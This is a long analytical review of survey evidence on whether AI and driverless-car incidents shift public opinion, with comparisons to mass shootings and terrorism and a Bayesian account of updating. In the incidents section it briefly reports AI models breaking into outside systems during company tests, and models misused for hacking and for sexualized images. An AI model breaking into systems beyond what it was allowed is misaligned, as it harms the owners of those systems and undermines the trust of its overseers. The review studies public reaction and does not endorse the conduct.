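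The design depends on two assumptions. One, which Muñoz and his co-authors call excludability, is that the interview date affects people's answers only through the event. In the Tempe example, including interviews after March 23 would break this assumption, because those answers would also reflect the Tesla crash. Uber's decision to stop testing and the governor's order raise a milder problem. Both were reactions to the crash, so the estimate includes their effects too. That combined effect may be more useful to anyone who wants to know what an incident does to opinion, but it might not apply to a crash that officials ignored.

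The other assumption, ignorability, is that whether someone answers before or after the event has nothing to do with their opinions. This often fails, because some people are easier to reach than others. In the 2014 round of the European Social Survey, people who needed more contact attempts were interviewed later in 18 of 21 countries. Older people and those without jobs tended to answer early. Suppose a survey about driverless cars reached mostly retired people in its first week and mostly young workers in its second. Because younger people are less afraid of the cars, fear would appear to fall between the two weeks, which would hide some of the effect of a crash in between.

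Researchers can check whether the earlier and later groups have a similar mix of ages, regions and education, and adjust for differences. They can also compare only people interviewed within a few days of the event, but the smaller sample widens the margin of error. These checks matter because the design gives false alarms too often. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million placebo tests, which look for effects where there should be none, on surveys from 40 countries. A sound method would find a significant effect in about 5% of such tests, but the actual rate was more than twice that, mainly because the mix of respondents changed during the survey or opinion was already drifting.

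No published study seems to have applied this design to an AI incident. The closest is *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), by Baumann, Urman and colleagues. They surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland before ChatGPT's launch and about 1,500 after it, and found lower acceptance of AI in the second survey. But the two surveys were separate, so the study has the problems of before-and-after comparisons, and the launch of a popular product isn't an incident.

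*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024, a preprint updated in June 2026) describes a suitable source of data, an automated survey that has asked 11 randomly chosen members of an online panel every day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. Jones designed it partly to collect comparable answers before, during and after incidents, and he publishes the data. Because he draws new people at random each day, the groups before and after an incident should be fairly similar.

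The survey's small sample makes reactions to incidents hard to detect. Jones pays for the survey himself, at about three dollars a day. Judging from his comparison of men and women, answers on his seven-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1.6. Comparing the 30 days before an incident with the 30 days after it would mean 330 people in each group and a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. With one week on each side, the margin would be half a point. An incident with the same effect as the mock article on AI's risks would shift the average by about 0.27 points if a third of people read about it. So the survey could probably detect a large national reaction that lasted a month but would miss a small or short one. Support has also been falling by about one point a year since April 2025, so part of any drop would come from that trend.

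### Opinion since robotaxis spread

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, now operate in several American cities, but national opinion has not become clearly more favorable. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) uses a survey that has asked the same questions each summer. Drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and self-driving private cars over the period, but more comfortable with automated subways and trains. In Gallup's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, James reports that the share of Americans who think roads would be safest with only driverless cars fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in October 2025. The share who would own or lease one was 19% both times, although more people now expect the cars to be common within five years.

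In San Francisco, by contrast, support for allowing driverless cars to operate rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). GrowSF is an advocacy group that favors the cars, so an independent poll would be more convincing. The most common reason supporters gave, cited by 30%, was that the cars drive more safely than people. GrowSF says in *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) that earlier incidents, particularly with the company Cruise, had contributed to skepticism. If so, the skepticism did not prevent a majority from supporting the cars within two years.

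People in cities served by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, are more accepting of the cars than people elsewhere, according to Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*. But having the cars nearby doesn't guarantee support. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026 and found that most were skeptical of the cars' safety and only 5% had used a driverless ride service (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026).

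People who have ridden in driverless cars are far more comfortable with them than people who have not. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports on a February 2026 Pew survey in which 71% of adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in one. Four in ten people who had ridden in one were very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala (2026), in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 adults at about the same time and found that 72% of riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of people who had never ridden in one.

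Batur and Pendyala's survey can't establish their conclusion that experience shapes attitudes. People who were frightened of the cars presumably didn't book a ride, so riders would be more comfortable than others even if the ride had no effect. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those 65 and older, and men more than twice as likely as women. To separate the two explanations, researchers could offer rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and compare the halves afterwards. Riding can't have changed national opinion much yet. Only 7% of adults in the survey had ridden, so even if riding caused the whole difference in comfort between riders and other adults, it would have raised the share who are comfortable by less than 4 points, from 21% to the 25% measured.

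People who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely as those who hadn't to trust AI-powered transportation and to support public investment in it. But Batur and Pendyala found that both groups were equally likely to want communities to have a say in how transportation uses AI, as three in four Americans do.

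## What happened to opinion after the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026?

Unlike the Tempe crash, which happened on one day and involved one kind of product, the incidents of 2025 and 2026 involved chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks on their own), and several overlapped or unfolded over months. To judge their effect on opinion, we need surveys that repeat the same questions and have known interview dates, but these are scarce. Our World in Data, a research site, notes that most surveys of opinion on AI capture a single moment.

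As with driverless cars, figures from different pollsters can't be combined into a trend. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. In September, 39% told Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society, which was lower than YouGov's figure but higher than in Reuters and Ipsos's earlier polling. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys and found that the wording changed the percentages but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

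### The incidents

Five sets of events reached a wide audience:

- In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. In January 2026, it caused a second scandal because users were getting it to produce sexualized images of real women and children.
- In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Other families brought similar suits against AI companies.
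- In April 2026, attackers targeted the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.
- Between July and September 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic described four cases, which it made public between July 30 and September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). OpenAI, Meta and Google acknowledged cases of their own.
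- From September 2026, criminals made much more use of AI agents for hacking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise", according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

The attacks on Altman's home differ from the other incidents because no AI system failed. They might have made people think about why someone would be so angry at an AI company, or they might have made people sympathize with the company.

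### Opinion soured before the summer disclosures

Gallup's "more harm than good" figure rose from 31% to 39%, but the break-ins almost certainly didn't cause the increase. Semafor reported the result on July 29, the day before Anthropic's first disclosure, and Gallup had conducted earlier rounds of the survey in the spring. The rise undid two years of improvement, bringing the figure almost back to its 2023 level of 40%.

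Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 30, also found that more Americans saw more harm than good in AI's effect on their daily lives than in April 2025, when Quinnipiac had already described Americans as wary. Majorities also thought that AI was moving too fast well before any company disclosed a break-in. In January 2026, 59% said so in a Fox News survey, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and in May 71% said so to YouGov.

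Pew's annual question, by contrast, shows no clear change over the same year. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share was 52% on June 22–28, 2026. Both Grok scandals, the first lawsuit over the Californian teenager and the attacks on Altman's home happened between the two surveys. Pew interviewed 5,023 adults the first time and 3,488 the second, so the margin of error for the change is at least 2.2 points even before allowing for weighting, and the 2-point rise is consistent with no change.

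That total held steady while younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55%, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Gallup also found that young adults had become more negative. The share of adults under 30 who said AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in the latest year, the largest increase of any age group. The two organizations therefore agree about young adults but disagree about the country as a whole. The most likely reason is that they ask for different judgments, since people can decide that AI does more harm than good without becoming more worried about encountering it in daily life.

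The two waves of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey cover a shorter period, and the only listed events between them are the attacks on Altman's home. As described earlier, expectations about AI's effect on the country and opinions on regulation barely changed. So the attacks seem to have had no lasting effect on general attitudes, though a brief reaction could have faded in the two months before the second wave began on June 16.

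Individual answers were much less stable than the totals. The correlation between people's expectations of AI's impact in the first and second waves was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The first answer therefore accounts for only about 41% (0.64²) of the variation in the second. Some people must have become more optimistic while a roughly equal number became more pessimistic, as Zaller's account would predict.

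Reported use of AI fell between the first and second waves. The share of respondents who said they had used it almost every day in the past month dropped from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. This may reflect the season rather than a protest, because the second wave took place in June and July, when schools and colleges are out and many people are on vacation.

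### After the disclosures

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the cleanest before-and-after comparison for the summer. In the poll, published on September 30, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac described this as little changed since March. In between, four of the world's largest AI developers had acknowledged that their models had broken into other organizations' systems.

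"Little changed" doesn't rule out a small effect. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, Quinnipiac could have missed a real rise of three points. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported a rise of that size. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society went from 36% in August to 39% in a poll that ended on September 20. But each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the margin for the change is 4.2 points, and the "new high" could be chance. The August poll is also a poor baseline, since Anthropic had made its first disclosure at the end of July. The two series are consistent with anything from no effect to a modest one, but not with a jump like the 14 points that Morning Consult recorded after the Tempe crash.

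One reason may be that Quinnipiac asks about day-to-day life, and a break-in during a company's test harms nobody the respondent knows. People also seem to attribute more of the danger to other people than to the machines. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. Quinnipiac had not asked that question before, so the 33% may already include some effect of the disclosures.

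YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey for The Economist on September 18–21, draws a more dramatic conclusion than Quinnipiac did. It also found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

The gap between liberals and conservatives has grown on at least one question that YouGov has repeated. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could cause the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In September 2026, the shares were 61% and 44%. The incidents alone probably don't explain this change, since conservatives presumably heard about most of the same events but did not become more worried. Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it may explain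 the difference. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News, which gives his supporters a reason to reject them and his opponents a reason to take them seriously. The comparison starts in 2023, so liberals may also have become more worried long before the incidents.

Policy preferences moved a little more than general attitudes. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation in early October, six points more than in December 2025. Navigator is a left-leaning polling project, but majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more regulation. With about 1,000 people in each poll and typical weighting, the margin of error for the change would be between 5 and 6 points, so the rise is probably real but only just distinguishable from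 chance. The ten months between the polls included the second Grok scandal, the attacks on Altman's home, the disclosures and the first weeks of the rise in hacking.

The clearest change was in how many people saw AI as a priority. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. Of all the American series, this one's timing best fits an effect of the summer's events, because most of the rise came after August. AI still lagged far behind inflation and the cost of living, which 61% chose.

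A single poll taken after an incident can mislead about the incident's effect on opinion. In October, after a summer of break-ins and an autumn of hacking, a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. Annenberg had found a similar order in June and July, when 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, the highest share for any of the 13 areas it asked about, and 58% expected a negative effect on jobs. The questions differ, so the incidents may have deepened the worry about security, but they did not create it. The ABC poll also found that 57% called AI bad for society, but there is no earlier figure to compare that with.

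### When the event was a product

The largest changes in these surveys came earlier, and no accident preceded them. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52% between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys. The main AI news between those surveys was the spread of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on November 30, 2022. Over the next three years, through every incident up to June 2026, the share stayed between 50% and 52%.

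The Swiss study by Baumann and colleagues covers the same period in more detail. The researchers asked people about seven decisions that an AI system might make, including approving a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job and releasing a prisoner. The first survey ran from January 20 to February 12, 2022, and the second from July 26 to August 22, 2023. Averaged over the seven decisions, the share who found it "not acceptable at all" for AI to decide rose from 24% to 30%. The share who wanted only humans to decide, with no advice from AI, rose from 18% to 26%.

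Most of these decisions have little to do with a chatbot, and the survey began by defining AI for all respondents, with examples such as voice assistants, self-driving cars and facial recognition. If ChatGPT caused the change, a single product altered opinions of very different systems, much as one algorithm's failure did in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues. Acceptance held roughly steady among people with university degrees but fell among those with less education. Women became significantly less accepting in five of the seven decisions, while men did so only for loans.

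Using ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation, since only 45% of respondents had tried it by the second survey, though 96% had heard of it. News is the obvious alternative. AI's share of Swiss news coverage tripled over the period, and Baumann and colleagues suspect that stories about chatbots' errors and biases made people more skeptical, though they say their study can't identify the causes. The two surveys were seventeen months apart, so other things, including the general political mood, could also have affected opinion. Still, the American and Swiss results together suggest that a technology's arrival in everyday life can change attitudes as much as its failures do.

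### Outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is thinner, and much of it predates the incidents. The broadest series is an annual Ipsos survey of about 30 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses it to show that between 2024 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by four points, and the share whom the products made nervous rose by two. Between 2022 and 2025, the share seeing more benefits rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain. In India, the share who were nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025. Ipsos finished the 2025 interviews on April 4, three months before the first Grok scandal, so none of these changes can be a response to any incident on the list. They show that the American trend isn't universal, which counts against any explanation that relies only on what AI systems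 can do or on news that reached the whole world.

In July 2026, *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*, from the Work Foundation, a research group at Lancaster University, reported that 54% of UK adults were worried about employment, up 13 points from a year earlier. One in three thought AI could put their own job at risk, and there was a growing belief that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Those results came before most of the disclosures. In September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of public warnings about AI.

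### What else was changing opinion

Jobs are the best-supported rival explanation, at least for the change among young Americans. Pew asked in 2024 and again in June 2026 whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The share who thought so rose from 64% to 71%. McClain and Park's figures by age make it possible to compare that change with the change in general concern over the same two years:

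| Age group | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024–2026 | Change in share more concerned than excited, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | +8 points | +4 points |
| 65 and over | +5 points | no change |
| 50–64 | +3 points | −9 points |

The four age groups come in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance only once in 24 times. That is suggestive, but four groups with wide margins of error are weak evidence. The influence could also run the other way, because people who have turned against AI for a different reason may also give gloomier answers about jobs. The expectation of job losses is not new either. CBS News found in May 2026 that a majority thought AI would take away American jobs, as it had found throughout the previous year.

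Data centers explain less of the change in opinion than one might expect. They do cause anger, and in one poll described by RealClearPolling, 29% of people named higher electricity costs as their main worry, compared with 21% who named job losses. But in the Annenberg survey, opposition to local data centers rose steeply while people's expectations of AI's effect on the country did not worsen. Opposition rose 15 points among Republicans, from 39% to 54%, and 12 points among Democrats, which also differs from the partisan pattern that YouGov found. People seem able to dislike data centers without changing their minds about AI. Data centers could still have contributed to the rise in AI's salience, since they were an issue in many local campaigns that autumn.

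The midterm elections make Navigator's whole series harder to interpret. Salience rose fastest between August and early October, when campaigning was heavy. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) describes a 3,000-fold increase in such spending since 2024. Most of these ads were not about AI, but viewers who noticed they were made with it may have started to think of AI as a political issue. If salience falls in the months after the November 3 vote, the campaign probably caused part of the rise. If it stays at 21% or higher, the incidents and warnings become a more plausible explanation.

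Executives' warnings are the hardest cause to separate from the incidents, because respondents may well have seen the warnings and the break-in as the same story. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, as Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In the Reuters poll that month, 69% of Americans said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents.

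The break-ins and the executives' warnings may also be connected. If the break-ins helped persuade executives to speak out, and their warnings then alarmed the public, the incidents indirectly caused part of that alarm. Kasperson and colleagues would call this amplification. But the executives had other reasons to speak, including how fast their models were improving. The polls can't show how much the public would have reacted if the companies had disclosed the break-ins and said nothing more.

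The effects of the earlier incidents are no easier to isolate. Between Gallup's 2025 and 2026 surveys, Grok caused two scandals, several families sued over chatbots, and young people's expectations about work got worse. A single 8-point difference cannot be divided among four or five possible causes. The design that Muñoz and his co-authors describe works best for an incident that happens on a single day. It would help much less with the summer's disclosures, which came out over more than a month, from one company after another. Someone interviewed in late August had heard about some of the break-ins but not yet about others.

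## Do shifts after an incident last, and are they reasonable?

The AI surveys are too recent to show whether the added concern of autumn 2026 will last. Pollsters have tracked opinion for longer around mass shootings and terrorist attacks, asking the same questions before an event, just after it and months later. An older theory of why attention fades helps interpret those polls.

### Why attention fades

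The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, experts and interest groups know about a problem but the public mostly ignores it, although conditions may be at their worst. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that the country can solve the problem quickly. People then learn what a solution would cost, and some realize that they benefit from what causes the problem. Interest declines, partly because a newer issue is starting to draw attention. After that, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the laws and agencies created during the alarm usually remain.

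Downs expected only some problems to follow this course, typically those that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and lose their drama after a while. Suicides linked to chatbots fit this description well, since they affect few families and millions of people find chatbots useful. Widespread job losses would not fit it. Downs also thought environmental concern would fade more slowly than most, because nearly everyone could see pollution and people could blame a few large companies for much of it. AI also has a few large companies that people could blame.

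The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the events that start such cycles, which he called "focusing events". He defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, affect a particular place or community, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that events changed the political agenda most where organized groups were ready to use them.

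The Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 is a clear example of a focusing event. A tanker struck a reef in Alaska and spilled 10 million gallons of crude oil, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The act phased in double hulls for tankers and banned some ships from the sound where the spill happened (AI Impacts, *Examples of Warning Signs*, 2023). The AI break-ins of summer 2026 are a weaker focusing event because the companies disclosed them one at a time over more than a month, and no town or group could say it had been the victim.

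### Support for gun laws after mass shootings

For decades, Gallup has asked Americans whether laws on the sale of firearms should be stricter. It usually asks in October but has added polls after some of the worst shootings.

| Shooting | Before | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy Hook school, December 2012 | 43% (October 2011) | 58% (December 2012) | 49% (September 2013) |
| Parkland school, February 2018 | 60% (October 2017) | 67% (March 2018) | 61% (October 2018) |
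| Uvalde school, May 2022 | 52% (October 2021) | 66% (June 2022) | 57% (October 2022) |

Support rose by 12 points on average, then fell by 8 within four to nine months. With around 1,000 people in each poll, the margin of error for any one change is at least 4.4 points, so the changes around Parkland are only just distinguishable from chance.

It is harder to say whether the remaining third was a lasting effect. After Uvalde, support settled at 56% in both 2023 and 2024, 4 points above the 52% measured in 2021, before the shooting. But support had been 57% in 2020, so the 2021 figure may have been unusually low, and the shooting may have had no lasting effect.

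In *Critical Events and Attitude Change* (2019), Jon Rogowski and Patrick Tucker used a nationally representative panel that interviewed the same Americans before and after Sandy Hook. They found no evidence that support for gun control rose, either overall or in any of the political and demographic groups they examined. Gallup's two polls were 14 months apart, so some of its 15-point rise may have come before the shooting. The questions also differed. Because the panel reinterviewed the same people, a change in who agreed to answer can't be mistaken for a change of mind, so the true effect of Sandy Hook was probably smaller than Gallup's figures suggest.

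Benjamin Newman and Todd Hartman's *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control* (2019) found more support for stricter laws among people who live near a mass shooting, especially a recent one. But Barney and Schaffner re-examined the question in the same journal and found that Democrats and Republicans near a shooting moved in opposite directions. If that is right, average opinion can stay flat even when an event changes the views of both groups.

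The effect on legislation differs from the effect on opinion. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2016) used 25 years of state gun bills to compare states that had suffered a mass shooting with states that hadn't. A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in the state over the following year by 15%. In states with Republican legislatures, it increased the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions by 75%. In states with Democratic legislatures, the study found no significant effect on the laws enacted.

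A shock creates an opportunity to legislate, and the people already in power decide what to do with it. Congress passed a gun law a month after Uvalde, when support was near its peak, and the law stayed in force after support fell. After Sandy Hook, a Senate proposal to extend background checks got 54 votes in April 2013, six short of the 60 it needed.

### Attitudes after terrorist attacks

Researchers have studied terrorism more than AI incidents, and several attacks have happened in the middle of a survey, which lets researchers compare answers from before and after. Nobody has yet managed this for an AI incident. The German Socio-Economic Panel interviews the same households every year, and in 2001 it reached some of them before September 11 and some after. Simone Schüller used this timing in *The Effects of 9/11 on Attitudes Toward Immigration* (2016) to show that the attacks made Germans'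 attitudes to immigration more negative, by about 40% of the standard deviation in one person's answers over time. The attacks happened on another continent, so an incident evidently doesn't have to be nearby to affect opinion.

How long such effects last depends on where people live. Joscha Legewie's *Terrorist Events and Attitudes toward Immigrants* (2013) examines responses to the Bali bombing of October 12, 2002, which happened during interviews for a European survey. The bombing's effect on views of immigrants varied considerably in size and duration across nine countries. Legewie linked regional differences to economic conditions, the size of the immigrant population and how much contact people had with immigrants. An estimate of how fast alarm fades in one country would therefore be a poor guide to others.

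Salience seems to fade more reliably. In early November 2015, 3% of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's most important problem. In December, after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, 16% did, but the share fell back to single digits by the following spring. After September 11, concern about the economy similarly gave way to concern about terrorism, then recovered within months.

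Amélie Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (2023) combined more than 300 studies covering over 400,000 respondents. Terrorism was associated with more hostility toward other groups, more conservative views and more support for leaders, but the average effects were modest. Many of the studies measured attitudes soon after an attack or after showing people material about one, so they provide little evidence about attitudes over the following year.

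The most lasting change appears among people with a personal connection to the victims. Eitan Hersh's *Long-Term Effect of September 11 on the Political Behavior of Victims' Families and Neighbors* (2013) used linked official records on individuals rather than survey answers. Twelve years after the attacks, victims' relatives and neighbors were still more politically active than comparable people, and they had become more Republican. These groups are too small to noticeably affect a national poll, but they may influence policy more than national opinion does, because Birkland's focusing events influence policy through organized people. The parents who sued AI companies over their children's deaths could still be campaigning long after most of the public has forgotten the lawsuits.

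### Would a disaster bring strong AI rules?

People who want strict limits on AI often talk about a "warning shot", an incident bad enough to prompt strong safety measures but not so bad that it is too late for them. AI Impacts quotes a stricter definition, under which a warning shot must itself be a global catastrophe, and prefers "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, whether or not it does much harm. The debate over AI mostly uses the first, looser sense.

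The hopeful argument is that a visible disaster would give legislators a reason to spend political effort on the worst risks of AI, which are abstract and which nobody has seen cause harm. It would also show people that others were worried too, which makes it easier to speak up. Some past cases support this. In 1972, the public learned that researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left syphilis untreated in hundreds of Black men for decades, and Congress passed the National Research Act two years later. Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could damage the ozone layer, but governments agreed to phase them out only in 1987, two years after the discovery of the hole over Antarctica. Chernobyl led to two international treaties within months.

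In each of these cases the cause was fairly clear and some of the groundwork had already been done. By 1985, the United Nations Environment Programme had been organizing talks about ozone for years, and substitutes for the chemicals were being developed. The treaties after Chernobyl came from an international agency that already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and AI has no such agency.

The pessimists doubt that an AI disaster would teach a clear lesson. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy attempt at disaster that people could stop and learn from. Any survivable disaster would therefore come from a much weaker system, and companies could say that it taught a different lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological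 weapon, for example, companies might argue that the real danger was bad users and that they had to hurry to build better defenses. The same page notes that scientists still disagree about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, and that even the possibility did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research.

AI incidents have already produced responses of this kind. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a hacking operation. It argued that it should keep developing such models because the same abilities are crucial for defending against attacks. That may be correct, but any future cyberattack would strengthen the same argument. It can also be hard to tell whether AI played a part in an incident. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was not clear whether the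 attackers had used AI.

A disaster could even speed up AI development. AI Impacts lists among its related terms the "Sputnik moment", an event that makes a country realize a competitor has an ability it lacks. An AI-assisted attack by a rival state might well have that effect, because the government under attack would want better AI of its own.

Misattribution can also work against a technology. AI Impacts describes how opposition to genetically modified crops rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, after mad cow disease appeared in people and scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither event involved modified crops, but national bans followed and led to a halt on approvals across the European Union. *Will there be warning shots?* makes a similar point about the American invasion of Iraq, which had little to do with the September 11 attacks. Some officials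 already wanted to invade, and the attacks gave them an opportunity.

Both sides could therefore accept that an event gives an advantage to whoever already has a plan and enough support, which is also what Luca and his co-authors found in state legislatures. They disagree mainly about whether supporters of strict AI rules are in that position, and whether a disaster would arrive while there was still time to act.

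By early December 2026, the incidents of that year had been followed by three major proposals in the US Congress but no law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. Only four months had passed since Anthropic's first disclosure, and the National Research Act took two years, so it is too early to call the lack of a law a failure. It would also be wrong to credit the incidents with the bills, since technology executives were calling for a slowdown at the same time. One of the three, the draft SAFE AI Act, would bring in most of its measures only after 18 months. If concern about AI fades as quickly as support for gun laws did after Uvalde, it will be gone long before those measures start.

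### Availability cascades

Whether this fading is good depends on whether the alarm was justified. The best-known argument for distrusting such alarm is *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They start from Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people judge how likely something is by how easily they recall examples, and add that people get those examples from one another.

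A cascade starts when some people express alarm about a risk. Others know little about it and reasonably take the alarm as evidence, so they become worried and say so. Their comments make the danger easier for the next person to recall. Some people who doubt the danger keep quiet, because questioning it after a death can make them seem callous. Each new voice looks like independent confirmation, although thousands may be reacting to the same event. Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". One of their examples is the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical used on apples. A television report linked it to cancer in children, demand for apples fell, and the manufacturer withdrew the product. Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence did not justify the reaction, though defenders of the campaign still dispute this.

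Excessive fear can do serious damage even if it is temporary. After September 11, many Americans avoided flying and drove instead, which is much more dangerous per mile. The extra driving lasted about a year. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on American roads in the 12 months after the attacks than would be expected from earlier years, or about six times the number of people aboard the four hijacked planes. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on how many people would have died on the roads anyway.

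Kuran and Sunstein wanted institutions, such as expert review of proposed rules, to protect officials from sudden surges of public demand. Their argument is strongest for hazards that experts have already measured, such as airliner crashes, whose frequency was known before September 11. With a new technology, there may be no good estimate for the public to return to, and an accident may be some of the best evidence available.

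### How much should one death change an estimate?

Suppose people believe a new driverless car kills one person per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. After the cars have driven 3 million miles, one of them kills a pedestrian. That record alone implies a rate of about 33 deaths per 100 million miles. A single death is too little data to justify believing that figure, but it would be unreasonable to ignore the death, because at the assumed rate the chance of any death in 3 million miles was only about 3%.

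Bayesian statistics provides a way to combine the earlier belief with the new evidence. A common choice for an unknown rate is the gamma distribution, a family of curves that describes which rates a person considers plausible. It has a convenient property here. The earlier belief acts as if the person had already observed a certain number of deaths over a certain number of miles, and updating simply adds the new deaths and miles to those:

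new estimate = (prior deaths + new deaths) / (prior miles + new miles).

If the earlier belief is worth 100 million miles of experience, it counts as one death in 100 million miles. Adding the crash gives two deaths in 103 million miles, or about 1.9 per 100 million, nearly double the earlier estimate. If the belief is worth 1 billion miles, it counts as ten deaths, and adding the crash gives 11 deaths in 1,003 million miles, or about 1.1 per 100 million. Two people can therefore reason correctly about the same crash and react very differently, because the one who had less reason to be confident before will change their estimate more.

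The result can be larger still if someone thinks the cars might be very dangerous. Suppose a person thought there was a 90% chance that the cars were as safe as human drivers and a 10% chance that they killed 20 people per 100 million miles. The probability of exactly one death in 3 million miles is about 3% in the first case and 33% in the second. After the crash, this person should put the chance that the cars are that dangerous at about 56%. The increase follows from the person's initial beliefs and the crash, though an observer might call it panic.

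This makes it hard to judge from a poll whether the public overreacted. After the Tempe crash, the share of Americans who thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers rose by 14 points. But a poll counts how many people hold a view, not how far each person's estimate moved. If many people already thought the cars were about as safe as human drivers, raising their estimate of the cars' relative risk from 1.0 to 1.1 would be enough to change their answers, so a large swing can come from small, sensible revisions.

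The same arithmetic gives a standard for how long concern should last. If the fleet drives another 100 million miles without a death, the person with the weaker prior belief now counts two deaths in 203 million miles, so the estimate returns to about 1.0. A fleet that covers 2 million miles a week would take about a year to do that. Concern should therefore fall as safe miles accumulate, not merely because the news has moved on. By this standard the public can be wrong to calm down as well as to become alarmed. Much of the support for stricter gun laws after Uvalde seems to have faded because the news moved on, since nothing in the following four months had shown that shootings were less of a problem.

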